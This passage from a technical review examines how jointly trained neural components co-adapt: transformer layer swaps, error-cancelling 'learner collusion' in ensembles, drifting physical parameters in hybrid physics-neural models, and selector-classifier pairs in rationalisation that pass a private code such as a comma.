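All three together reached 76.7%, compared with 85.6% for intact networks. The original networks lost no accuracy on their own tasks. When both networks trained on CIFAR-10, the combinations matched the intact networks, so the remaining gap probably came from the difference between the data sets.

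The shared module acts as a common standard, like the kelvin scale in the thermometer example. Each extractor has to produce features the module can use, and classifiers trained on such features become partly interchangeable. The features need not be very similar. The rotation module produced more strongly correlated features than the class module (0.38 versus 0.19), but its combinations were less accurate.

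Compatibility was harder to add later. When the two networks started from different pre-trained weights, their combinations reached only 19.7% with the shared rotation module and 52.3% with the shared class module. Combinations of networks that started from the same pre-trained weights reached 74.3% without any shared module.

*Mixture of Training* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. The method cuts a pre-trained model into blocks and trains each block of a new model in the context that the old one supplies. The new blocks exchange no gradients, but they all adapt to the same pre-trained model. The method then assembles them into one network.

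### Transformers

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2014 test on a transformer by freezing its lower layers, resetting the upper ones and retraining them on the same data. Recent studies have skipped, swapped, reset or transplanted layers instead, usually without retraining. These studies show that transformer layers depend on one another, but they do not show whether new upper layers could relearn that dependence.

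Transformers often tolerate changes to one layer. Each layer adds its output to a running total that passes directly to later layers, so most of the signal survives if one contribution is missing. Bhojanapalli (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, found that image transformers withstood the removal of almost any single layer. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports a similar test on an image transformer and on GPT-2, an early language model. Resetting the feed-forward part of one layer to random weights did by far the most damage in the first layer and often caused no collapse elsewhere. The good results for early cuts in 2014 are consistent with this, because that experiment kept the first layers and replaced the ones above them.

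Larger changes reveal more dependence between layers. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that skipping or repeating a block of layers in a 36-layer language model did little harm within some ranges of depth, but accuracy collapsed when the block included layers from both before and after layer 6. Kim and Lim's results for groups of adjacent layers also suggest that single-layer tests understate dependence.

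The result can also depend on how researchers swap the layers. *No Free Swap* (2026) compares two tests, one that copies a layer's weights into another layer's position and one that exchanges the two layers. In the language model Qwen3-8B, the tests gave different results for which layers were safest to remove, and removing layers based on the exchange test did several times less damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests worked equally well.

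Layers from different versions of one model are often interchangeable. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) swaps layers between the language model OLMo2-13B and its fine-tuned version. Replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 0.001, and replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002. Replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. The paper suggests that later layers are more tightly coupled to their neighbours, but differences this small are weak evidence for that. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that combining layers from base and fine-tuned versions of a language model did not generally disturb its judgments.

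These results are weak evidence about layers from unrelated models. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two versions share most of their training, like those of Gygli and colleagues' networks that started from the same pre-trained weights. For speech models with different training histories, *Lost but not erased* (2026) allowed 2,000 steps of adaptation after splicing in layers, to correct for rotated or shifted internal signals.

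Two recent studies froze some layers and trained others. *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) adds new layers to a partly trained language model. Freezing the old layers at first gave higher average accuracy than training all the layers together as soon as the new ones were added, although immediate joint training did better on some benchmarks. The old layers were later trained too, so the result does not show what training the new layers alone could have achieved.

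Touchent and de la Clergerie adapted a 22-layer French language model to medical text in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026). Temporarily changing the training task improved the average score by 2.8 points. Freezing only the lowest eight layers during that phase removed the gain, while freezing seven middle layers preserved it. The gain could have disappeared because the frozen low layers lacked features the temporary task would have taught them, rather than because co-adaptation was broken. The 2014 control ruled out that explanation by freezing layers that had already finished training on the task.

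## Ensemble members whose errors cancel

An ensemble is a group of models that attempt the same task and whose predictions are averaged. The correct answer serves as the reference function for every member, so researchers can measure each member's error separately. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) reports perhaps the most direct measurement of mutual error compensation. Jointly trained members made large individual errors that cancelled in the average, and their ensembles did worse on new data than ensembles of separately trained members.

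### The ambiguity decomposition

Suppose M members predict f₁ to f_M for an input whose correct answer is y, and the average of their predictions is f̄. With squared error, the two ways of training minimise

independent: (1/M) Σⱼ (fⱼ − y)²

joint: (f̄ − y)²

Independent training minimizes the average of the members' individual losses, while joint training minimizes the loss of their averaged prediction. Joint training seems the natural choice because people use the averaged prediction.

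To see how the two objectives differ, split each member's error into its deviation from the ensemble and the ensemble's own error:

fⱼ − y = (fⱼ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring this and averaging over the members gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero, which leaves

mean individual error = ensemble error + diversity

where diversity is the average of (fⱼ − f̄)². Diversity is therefore the mean individual error minus the ensemble error. Krogh and Vedelsby published this result, known as the ambiguity decomposition, in 1994. Jeffares and colleagues defined diversity by the same subtraction for other losses and showed that, for any twice-differentiable loss, it is still a weighted measure of how far the members spread around the ensemble.

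Here are three pairs of predictions for a target of 10:

| Predictions | Mean individual error | Ensemble error | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 and 9 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 15 and 5 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The members that predict 12 and 9 each miss the target of 10 slightly, and averaging removes most of their error. Ensembles of independently trained networks benefit from this kind of diversity. The members that predict 15 and 5 are far more diverse, but their ensemble is no better than one whose members both predict 10. The joint objective gives these two ensembles the same loss, while the independent objective gives the first a loss of 25 and the second a loss of 0.

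An older method, negative correlation learning, also rests on this decomposition. Liu and Yao introduced it in 1999 to discourage members from making the same errors. Each member minimises its own squared error plus a penalty, which is the member's deviation from the ensemble mean times the sum of the other members' deviations. All the deviations sum to zero, so the others' sum is minus the member's own deviation. The penalty on correlated errors therefore equals −(fⱼ − f̄)², which rewards diversity.

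### From independent to joint training

Jeffares and colleagues blended the two objectives with a weight β, which runs from 0 for independent training to 1 for joint training:

loss = (1 − β) × mean individual error + β × ensemble error

Substituting the decomposition gives a simpler form:

loss = ensemble error + (1 − β) × diversity

For the predictions 15 and 5, the loss is 25 at β = 0, 2.5 at β = 0.9 and 0 at β = 1. Members that predict 10 + c and 10 − c have a loss of (1 − β)c². If β is above 1, increasing their diversity by raising c lowers the loss without limit, so β has to stay at or below 1.

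Jeffares and colleagues argued that members can inflate their diversity by shifting their predictions in opposite directions. They called this "learner collusion", though each member only follows the gradient of a shared loss. They described the joint objective as containing an extra term for diversity, which is easy to maximise on the training data. But Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* that if the ensemble's prediction stays the same, extra diversity brings no net gain because the mean individual error rises by the same amount, so joint training permits cancelling errors without rewarding them.

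Cancelling errors can still arise when training does not reward them. Suppose two members both start by predicting 0 when the target is 10. The gradient of the joint loss is the same for both predictions, but in a neural network, how far each prediction moves also depends on that member's weights. If the first member's prediction always moves three times as far as the second's, training ends with predictions of 15 and 5. Their average is correct, so the gradient is zero and both errors remain. If the members were trained independently, both would reach 10, the second more slowly.

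Any β below 1 pushes the members back together, but only weakly when β is close to 1. Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019) had studied the same kind of blend in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*. For members that each output a single number, they calculated that the loss's curvature around its minimum is 1/(1 − β) times as large for changes to the average as for changes that leave the average alone. At β = 0.99, gradient descent therefore removes the ensemble's error about 100 times faster than it removes disagreement between members.

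Jeffares and colleagues gave another explanation of why β matters most near 1. With squared error, training on the blended loss is equivalent to training each member on its own towards a shifted target, y − α(f̄ − y), where β = 1 − 1/(1 + α)². The shift compensates for the ensemble's current error. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and the ensemble predicts 9. At β = 0.75, α is 1 and each member trains towards 11. At β = 0.99, α is 9 and each member trains towards 19.

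### Three measurements

Jeffares and colleagues looked for cancelling errors by training ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four regression data sets. They varied β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, repeated the experiment ten times and took three measurements on test data.

Diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β and rose sharply near β = 1. There it was often much larger than the ensemble's squared error, meaning the members' predictions were further from one another than the ensemble's prediction was from the correct answers.

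The researchers calculated each member's constant offset, which is its average prediction minus the ensemble's average prediction, and subtracted it from all of that member's predictions. If one member is always 5 too high and another always 5 too low, this corrects both. The offsets sum to zero, so subtracting them leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged. In jointly trained ensembles, subtracting them typically removed about half of the diversity.

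*Dependence on other members.* They removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random, 100 times for each ensemble, and averaged the remaining members' predictions. The error rose steeply for ensembles trained with β close to 1 and very little for the others. In the example where the two members predict 15 and 5, removing either one raises the squared error from 0 to 25.

The offsets are the most specific evidence of error compensation. Removing members would also hurt performance if they handled different parts of the task, but a constant offset that other members cancel adds nothing to the ensemble's output. The remaining half of the diversity is harder to interpret because it could include both useful disagreement and errors that cancel differently on each input, and the measurement does not separate them.

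### The cost in accuracy

On ImageNet, independent training won for all eight network designs that Jeffares and colleagues tried, by between 4.2 and 13.6 percentage points. These are three of the results, with every ensemble judged by its combined prediction:

| Member network | Members | Independent training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.62% | 60.81% |
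| SqueezeNet | 5 | 56.25% | 42.69% |

Accuracy also falls mainly near β = 1. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ensembles of five ResNets had their worst test accuracy under fully joint training. With a simpler convolutional network, the test loss was lowest at an intermediate β, so some joint training can help.

Constant offsets are the most clearly artificial part of the diversity, but they cancel on new inputs too. They therefore do no direct harm to the intact ensemble and cannot explain these losses.

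Learner collusion could raise the test error in two other ways. First, some errors vary with the input and cancel only where the training data forced them to, as x + x² and −x did at 0 and 1. Second, the ensemble loses the usual benefit of averaging. If M members make unrelated errors of equal variance, averaging divides that variance by M. But if every member computes the same function plus its own offset, the average is just that function, with all its errors. Jeffares and colleagues emphasised this lack of genuine diversity, and described such an ensemble as one prediction disguised as several.

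They supported their account by tracking the gap between test loss and training loss on the CIFAR data sets. The gap levelled off under independent training and grew much larger under joint training. This fits both ways of raising the test error, but does not show which one was responsible. The jointly trained ensembles also learned the training data more slowly, so overfitting may not have been the only problem.

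The Facebook posts data set, one of four in the earlier experiments, was an exception. Diversity rose sharply near β = 1 there too, but the test error hardly changed. Jeffares and colleagues explained that a single input feature seemed to contain almost all the useful information, so losing genuine diversity did little harm. If that is right, large cancelling errors can be harmless as long as no member is removed.

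### Other explanations for the failure

In 2015, Stefan Lee and colleagues suggested that joint training fails because every member receives the same gradient. Jeffares and colleagues replied that members receive the same gradient only when the ensemble averages scores, the numbers a classifier converts to probabilities. When the ensemble averages probabilities, the gradients differ between members, but joint training still does badly.

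Webb and colleagues observed that in jointly trained ensembles of large networks, one member became accurate by itself while all the others stayed poor. They called this model dominance. The member with the lowest error after three passes through the data went on to dominate. Ensembles of very small networks did not show this pattern.

Jeffares and colleagues regard dominance as a symptom of learner collusion. The example with unequal responses suggests how dominance and collusion might be related. If the second member barely responds, training ends near 20 and 0 instead of 15 and 5. If the members predict numbers, both are then badly wrong. In a classifier that averages scores, however, doubling all of one member's scores does not change which class scores highest, so that member would look accurate by itself and the other useless. This explanation is only a sketch, and nobody appears to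 have tested it.

Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, proposed a different mechanism for ensembles that average probabilities. They define a member's responsibility for a training example as the probability it gives to the correct answer, divided by the sum of all members' probabilities for that answer. In joint training, the gradient a member receives from an example is proportional to its responsibility. If one member of a two-member ensemble gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.01, the second has a responsibility of only about 1%. The second member needs more correction but gets almost none, because the first already gives the correct answer a high probability. Lin and colleagues call this "responsibility starvation".

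They tested the idea on language models, training eight small sets of adjustments (adapters) to one frozen model together on multiple-choice questions. With the model Llama 3.2-3B, every jointly trained member had a higher loss than uniform guessing, even though the ensemble predicted well. Three of the eight members gave the same answer letter to every question in one benchmark. With Qwen3-4B, these were the losses on the training data:

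| Training | Ensemble loss | Mean individual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint (β = 1) | 0.261 | 4.366 |
| Mostly joint (β = 0.9) | 0.020 | 0.061 |
| Independent (β = 0) | 0.004 | 0.005 |

The table uses Jeffares and colleagues' β, which runs in the opposite direction to Lin and colleagues' β. Joint training had the highest ensemble loss, even though it minimised only that loss. It did worse even on the training data, so overfitting cannot explain this result. Lin and colleagues trained each setting only once, but for all four language models they tried, the most accurate setting on held-out questions included some individual loss.

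They also restarted training from the jointly trained Llama members after one pass through the data, with a weight of 0.1 on the individual loss. Within about 20 steps, the members' individual losses had moved close together. The ensemble's training loss fell below that of a copy that continued purely joint training.

In a smaller experiment, Lin and colleagues knew that the best ensemble of eight simple classifiers contained two groups of four, each sensitive to a different feature of the input. Purely joint training had failed to find this arrangement in 14 of 24 runs at the first check, and in 9 after training for five times as long. With a weight of just 0.01 on the individual loss, all 24 runs found it quickly. The purely joint runs that succeeded had a slightly lower test loss than the others. The joint objective can therefore have a very good solution that gradient descent often misses.

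Starvation makes some members inaccurate, but their errors don't have to cancel for the ensemble to succeed, because a better member outweighs a poor one. The offsets that Jeffares and colleagues reported are stronger evidence of compensation, but they come from small networks that predict numbers. Their classification results could reflect cancelling errors, starvation or both.

### When joint training works

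Very small members can benefit from joint training. Webb and colleagues trained an ensemble of 256 networks, each with only four hidden units, to classify pictures of clothing. The error was 16.3% with independent training and 10.3% with β = 0.95, while a single network with the same total number of parameters had an error of 10.2%. Members this small cannot do the task well alone, so training each one to do it alone makes the ensemble worse. For ensembles of large DenseNets on CIFAR-100, independent training was better. With the largest members, its error was 17.8%, compared with 22.1% for joint training.

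Adding a little individual loss also made the ensemble of 256 networks less fragile. At β = 0.99, the ensemble was as accurate as one trained fully jointly, and it stayed that accurate after Webb and colleagues removed more than half of its members. The fully joint ensemble lost accuracy quickly when they removed members. Webb and colleagues likened the effect of the individual loss to the aim of dropout.

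Jeffares and colleagues had less success with dropping whole members at random during training. On CIFAR-10, they removed up to 60% of the members from each batch. Diversity fell, as they had hoped, but the ensemble's accuracy did not improve. Each member trained on fewer examples and became weaker, which offset any benefit from reducing the cancellation.

Members can also become worse in ways that help the ensemble on new data. Brazowski and Schneidman (2020), in *Collective Learning by Ensembles of Altruistic Diversifying Neural Networks*, trained each network on its own loss plus a moderate reward for disagreeing with the others. On CIFAR-10, individual accuracy fell, but the best ensembles beat independently trained ones by 1.7% with two networks and by 7.3% with fifty. Ensembles of ten correctly classified some test images that every member got wrong. This can happen when the members'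 wrong answers differ. Suppose two members each give the correct class a probability of 0.45, but one gives the remaining 0.55 to class A and the other gives it to class B. Both choose wrongly, but their average gives the correct class 0.45 and A and B 0.275 each.

Özdogan and colleagues reported a larger gain from joint training. They trained a network to recognise which of 39 speech sounds a person was hearing from magnetic recordings of brain activity. Because the recordings are very noisy, they ran the network on 100 recordings of the same sound, averaged the scores, and trained it to minimise the loss of the averaged scores. Accuracy, averaged over the sounds, was 64.1%, compared with 11.3% when they trained on single recordings and averaged the probabilities afterwards. For imagined digits, joint training did worse than the other method, at 41.8% compared with 52.6%.

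They concluded that diversity learned under a joint loss can generalise, and that its failure in ordinary ensembles needs another explanation. The comparison with ordinary ensembles is loose, though, because all 100 recordings went through the same network. An offset in that network would affect every recording equally, so it could not cancel in the average. The design therefore prevents the simplest form of learner collusion. The experiment shows that a joint loss can work well, but provides little evidence about members with separate weights.

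Other recent work avoids averaging during training. *Joint End-to-End Training of Weighted BP Decoder Ensembles* (2026) trains ten decoders, which correct errors in transmitted data, and updates only the decoder that does best on each block of data. This resembles a mixture of experts, in which different members handle different inputs. Opposite errors cannot cancel in this loss, but a decoder that is never the best receives no gradient. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trains language models one after another, citing the risk of poor solutions under joint training.

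Engineers can also train the members separately and make only a few choices jointly. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) chose settings such as the stopping time by the ensemble's performance on validation data instead of each member's. This generally worked as well as or better than choosing them individually, and it helped most clearly with the stopping time and a setting that adjusts how confident the predictions are. A shared stopping time can let members overfit a little when that helps the ensemble, but the members still receive no gradient that would adapt them to one another's errors.

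## A physical model trained together with a neural correction

Scientists often have an equation that describes a system closely but not exactly. A hybrid model combines the equation, whose parameters are fitted to data, with a neural network trained to correct the equation's errors. The correction can be added to the equation's output or multiplied by it. Unlike the members of an ensemble, the two components have different functions, and the equation's parameters have meanings outside the model, such as the period of a pendulum or the position of a robot's joint. Joint training can push those parameters far from their true values, because the network can compensate for the resulting errors in the equation's output.

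### Why the data do not fix the split

O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, illustrates the problem with a machine that turns effort x into work. In theory its output is βx, where β is its efficiency. The true β is 0.65, but friction wastes part of the effort, so the actual output is

r(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The losses vanish as x approaches zero, so β is the slope of r(x) at zero.

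Suppose someone ignores friction and fits βx to noisy measurements with x between 0.1 and 4. With 11 measurements, O'Hagan's estimate was 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 measurements it was 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012, which put it more than six standard deviations from the true value. The extra data barely changed the wrong estimate but made it look more certain. The estimate also depends on the range of x measured. Unlimited data would give 0.605 for x between 0.1 and 2, 0.565 between 0.1 and 4, and 0.529 between 2 and 6.

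The obvious remedy is to add a correction δ(x), which statisticians call the model discrepancy:

r(x) = βx + δ(x)

But for any β, the correction δ(x) = r(x) − βx makes the sum exact. At x = 4, where the machine produces about 2.17, the correction is −0.43 if β is 0.65 and −1.83 if β is 1. Even unlimited data would determine only the sum, so β is not identifiable.

Nothing then keeps β at its true value during gradient descent. If the correction can represent a straight line, an initial error in its slope can move β away from 0.65, just as A's error moved B away from zero in the earlier example of two components whose outputs are added.

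Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied this machine, modelling δ as a Gaussian process centred on zero (a probability distribution over smooth functions). The range of plausible values for β became much wider and no longer narrowed around a wrong value as data accumulated, but it still excluded 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data were accurate.

They recovered the true β only by building in realistic knowledge of the friction. They required δ and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and its slope to be negative at 0.5 and 1.5. The condition on the slope at zero determines β, because the slope of r(x) there is β plus the slope of δ. If the condition is false, the estimate will be wrong again. A machine that also wasted 5% of its output at every level of effort would have a slope of about 0.62 at zero, and the method would take that slope as β.

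Even the true β doesn't guarantee good predictions outside the range of the data. At x = 6 the machine produces 3.0. The equation alone predicts 3.9 with the true β of 0.65, and 3.4 with the biased value of 0.565. The biased value does better because it partly accounts for friction. Extrapolating well also requires knowing how the correction behaves at high x.

### Penalising the size of the correction

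When nobody knows the shape of the correction, one can ask for the smallest correction that fits the data. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, built a method called APHYNITY on this principle. It applies to systems whose state X changes over time, and writes the rate of change as

dX/dt = F_p(X) + F_a(X)

where F_p is the physical equation and F_a is a neural network. Among all pairs that reproduce the observed trajectories, the method looks for the one with the smallest F_a. In practice, a program simulates each trajectory from its starting state and minimises the size of F_a plus λ times the error of the simulation. It raises λ in proportion to the error that remains, so the demand for accuracy grows until the model fits.

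Yin and colleagues proved that this gives a unique F_p if the set of possible physical equations always contains a single closest match to the true dynamics. Closed convex sets have this property under the usual squared distance, and all the equations in their experiments formed such sets. If the set is not convex, two equations can be equally close, and the guarantee no longer holds. Even when F_p is unique, its parameters are not if two settings produce the same equation.

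They tested the method on three simulated systems whose true parameters they knew, leaving part of the physics out of the equation. This was the average error in the estimated parameters:

| System | Missing physics | Equation alone | Equation with penalised correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction and diffusion of two substances | Reactions | 67.6% | 2.3% |
| Damped wave | Damping | 10.4% | 0.3% |
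| Damped pendulum | Friction | 13.2% | 4.0% |

For the reaction–diffusion system, joint training without the penalty gave an error of 6.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding the correction, and the penalty reduced the remaining error by almost two thirds. The result also shows that when the split between the physical model and the correction is unidentifiable, large drift is possible but not inevitable. When Yin and colleagues supplied the complete reaction–diffusion equation, the penalised correction shrank almost to zero.

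The same principle can give a unique answer that is wrong. For the machine, where the output is a single number and nothing changes over time, the smallest correction is what remains after fitting the best straight line. With unlimited data between 0.1 and 4, the method would therefore choose β = 0.565, which is the estimate from ignoring friction altogether.

The penalty recovers the true parameters when the missing physics does not resemble the physics in the equation. In the pendulum, gravity pulls in proportion to the sine of the angle, while friction opposes the velocity. The product of the two averages to nearly zero over complete swings, so changing the gravity term would barely reduce the correction. In the machine, friction lowers the output at every x, much as a smaller β would, so the correction is smallest when β accounts for part of the friction.

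### Freezing the physical component

Another remedy is to fit the physical component first and then freeze it. Mishchenko and Gavrilin (2026), in *LawKAN*, a preprint by two independent researchers, compared this with joint training on real robot arms. To predict where an arm's hand will be, their model combines one rigid motion (a rotation and a shift) for each joint. Geometry fixes the rule for combining motions exactly, but real joints sit slightly out of place, and real arms may bend or slip. The physical component therefore has small constant adjustments for each joint, and a learned correction ψ multiplies each combined motion:

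R(A, B) = A · B · exp(ψ(A, B))

A is the motion accumulated so far, B is the next joint's motion, and exp turns the network's output into a rigid motion. The correction starts at zero, so the model initially follows the exact rule.

On the UR10 arm, joint training made the predictions worse. With 80 measured poses for training, the average test error was 0.736 mm, compared with 0.429 mm for the physical component trained without a correction. With 20 poses, the errors were 2.63 and 1.16 mm. In one of the 80-pose runs, Mishchenko and Gavrilin switched the correction off after joint training, and the error rose to 11.7 mm. The paper elsewhere gives 0.40 mm as the error with the correction still on, which may be the figure for that run. Joint training had therefore moved the physical component's parameters far from the solution it reaches when trained alone, and the correction had compensated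 for most of the resulting error.

Joint training also gave a slightly higher training error, 0.43 mm compared with 0.39 mm. The jointly trained model could have matched the physical component exactly by leaving ψ at zero, so overfitting alone cannot explain why training did not find that better fit.

Freezing the physical component before training the correction prevented the drift. These are the test errors in millimetres on three arms, with 80 training poses for UR10 and FR3:

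| Arm | Physical component only | Joint training | Joint training, correction off | Frozen physical component, then correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR10 | 0.429 | 0.736 | 11.7 | 0.433 |
| UR5 | 0.410 | 0.404 | 2.1 | 0.402 |
| FR3 | 1.40 | 1.09 | 10.2 | 1.12 |

The FR3 figure with the correction off comes from an earlier version of the correction, which gave an error of 1.38 mm when switched on. The parameters drifted about as badly on FR3 as on UR10, yet joint training did slightly better on FR3 than freezing them. The test error of the whole model therefore did not reveal the drift.

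Mishchenko and Gavrilin also calculated that the joint adjustments could have produced 98% of the correction on FR3 after joint training, but only 12% after freezing. The jointly trained correction therefore almost entirely duplicated what the physical component could do, while the other mostly added something new.

With a frozen physical component, the correction reduced the error on FR3 by about a fifth, and the result also beat the best conventional fit, at 1.33 mm. On UR10 and UR5 there was little to correct, and with small training sets the correction slightly increased the error, by 0.036 mm on UR10 with 40 poses, and on UR5 by 0.10 mm with 20 poses and 0.07 mm with 40.

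On four other arms, they froze a simpler physical component, with adjustments only for the tool and the joint angles. The test measured how widely the model's predictions scattered for sockets at fixed positions. The last column gives the full set of joint adjustments without a correction, again in millimetres:

| Arm | Simple component | Simple component, frozen, then correction | Full component |
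|---|---|---|---|
| KUKA iiwa14 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Panda | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Kinova Gen3 lite | 2.47 | 2.33 | 1.98 |
| A second FR3 | 1.49 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

The correction compensated for the simpler component on the KUKA and Panda arms, but not on the other two. Freezing the physical component prevents it from drifting, but also leaves its deficiencies in place. On an eighth arm, made by ABB, the correction trained on 320 poses reduced the error in a measured distance from 1.33 mm to 1.06 mm.

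Freezing the physical parameters doesn't make them correct either. In the machine example, it would fix β at 0.565 before the correction could account for friction. On the real arms, nobody knew the true joint adjustments, so the experiments measured only the predicted positions and distances. They give good evidence that freezing prevents drift on these arms, but they don't show whether the frozen values are physically correct. Most comparisons also used only five or ten random splits or starts.

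### When other data can settle the split

More data of the same kind cannot separate β from an unrestricted correction, but in some hybrid models a different experiment can separate the physical parameter from the correction. Suppose a drug's concentration decays at an unknown rate k, and a sensor reports an unknown increasing function of the concentration. A network learns the sensor's response while gradient descent fits k. One run starting from a concentration of 1 cannot determine k. If the model uses twice the true k, the concentration it predicts at each moment is the square of the true concentration, and the network can compensate by taking the square root before applying the true response.

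A second run from a known concentration of 2 removes the ambiguity. When the reading falls to the first run's starting level, the concentration must have halved. This takes time ln 2 / k, so the experimenter can calculate k without knowing how the sensor responds.

Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, developed a general method for models of this type, where the form of the equations of motion is known but the form of their link to the measurements is not. They proved results on when the link and the parameters are both identifiable and when they are not, and checked particular models using algebra on the differential equations. Such a check can show before training whether a model could fit the data well with a wrong parameter.

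In *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2024) studied hybrid models that learn to generate data. Existing versions, which assume the same prior distribution for the hidden quantities in every example, were unidentifiable in their experiments. They addressed this with meta-learning, which trains a model across many related tasks so that it can adapt to each one. They reported strong evidence on both synthetic and real data that this made the physical and neural components identifiable.

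## A text selector and a classifier that share a private code

A hybrid model's physical parameters can lose their meaning in joint training because only the combined output affects the loss. Words passed from one network to another can lose their meaning in the same way. In selective rationalisation, a selector network picks a few words from a text, and a classifier network classifies the text from those words alone. Engineers train the two together for accuracy and present the selected words as the explanation for the decision, but the pair can be accurate even if those words explain nothing.

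### How the pair learns

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced this design for fields such as medicine, where people need to check the basis for a prediction. The selector gives each word a probability of being picked. The training program draws a selection from these probabilities, passes it to the classifier and computes a cost:

(prediction − correct rating)² + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × switches

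A switch is a change from selected to unselected words or back, so the last term favours phrases over scattered words. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the two penalties.

The training data contain ratings but no examples of good selections. The program draws a few selections for each text and adjusts the selector to make low-loss selections more likely. Training therefore reinforces a selection whenever the current classifier predicts the rating well from it, whatever the reason.

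Lei and colleagues tested the method on about 1,000 beer reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about. When the selector picked 14% of the words to explain the rating for appearance, 96.3% of them came from sentences about appearance. An attention model, which learns how much weight to give each word, scored 80.6%. Because any word in a sentence about appearance counted as correct, these results show that the selector found the right topic, but not that its words justified the rating.

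### A comma for one class, a full stop for the other

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration of how a jointly trained selector and classifier can go wrong. The selector picks a single comma from every negative review and a single full stop from every positive one, and the classifier learns which mark goes with which class. If the selector can tell negative reviews from positive ones, the pair classifies every review correctly.

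The selector's reference function is to pick words that support the verdict, and the classifier's is to judge those words by their meaning. Here both components are wrong, but their errors compensate for each other. The comma is a private code, a signal that carries information in a form its human-readable label does not reveal. Researchers call this failure "degeneration".

The selection penalties even favour the code. The penalty is λ₁ + 2λ₂ for selecting one punctuation mark in the middle of a review and 6λ₁ + 2λ₂ for selecting a six-word phrase.

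Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, identified the conditions for such a code. The selector must be able to infer the label by itself, since otherwise its choice of mark would carry no information about the label. The classifier must also be flexible enough to learn whatever pattern it receives, because one that responded only to the ordinary meanings of words would ignore the mark.

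Yu and colleagues also built a selector that met the first condition by design. A separate network predicted the label from the full text and passed its prediction to the selector. They then trained new classifiers on the words that each selector had left out. These are the accuracies on reviews of a beer's appearance, with about eight words selected per review:

| Selection method | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from unselected words |
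|---|---|---|
| All words | 87.1% | 51.3% |
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Standard selector | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Selector given the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |

The selector with the predicted label matched the accuracy of the full text, yet removing the words it chose hurt performance less than removing random words. This is strong evidence that the selector and classifier shared a private code, because removing the chosen words should have hurt performance more if they had carried the evidence by their meaning.

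### Colour words as a code

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues looked for a code in the standard design, in which the selector gets no predicted label. They penalised selections that used more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. The selector tended to pick colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". The pair's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that used the full text.

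Most of these reviews begin by describing the colour, so a colour word is nearly always available to the selector. Yu and colleagues inferred that the selector had learned to select some colour words for positive reviews and others for negative ones, and that this code did not generalise well to new reviews.

The evidence is weaker than in the previous experiment because the code was inferred from the words selected. No reported test changed a colour in the selection to see whether the prediction changed. Colour can also be real evidence, as in a complaint about a "washed out yellow color". The loss of accuracy is not conclusive either, because a selector that picked weak evidence would also lose accuracy, and a perfect code would lose none if the selector could infer the label as well as the full-text classifier.

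### What a reader would wrongly conclude

Unselected words can still influence the decision, because the selector processes them and its choice can depend on them. A reader may overlook this influence because the classifier never receives those words.

One positive review praised a beer's "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" (the foam left on the glass), but the selector passed only the words "dark-brown/black color" to the classifier. If the selector was using those words as a code, it had already inferred the verdict from the whole review, perhaps mainly from the foam, and the classifier only decoded them. A reader would still conclude that the system based its verdict on colour and ignored the foam.

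The reader would also expect a different colour in the review to change the verdict, but the selector might pick another word instead, leaving the verdict unchanged. A reader would at least be suspicious if the selector picked only a comma, but could mistake a colour for the reason behind the verdict.

### Remedies that add an opponent

To prevent such a code, Yu and colleagues add a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector is penalised unless this classifier's loss exceeds the main classifier's by a set margin. If the selector uses the comma code, the unselected words still contain all the evidence, so the second classifier predicts the label well and the selector is penalised.

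In the colour-word experiment, this raised accuracy from 76.4% to 80.4%. It reduced the accuracy of predictions made from the unselected words from 85.8% to 73.6% for the selector that received the predicted label, but only from 74.6% to 73.2% for the standard selector. Both reduced accuracies are still far above chance, so much of the evidence remained outside the selection. The remedy also does not force the classifier to use the meaning of the words it receives, because a selector could pass on all the evidence together with a comma, and the classifier could rely on the comma.

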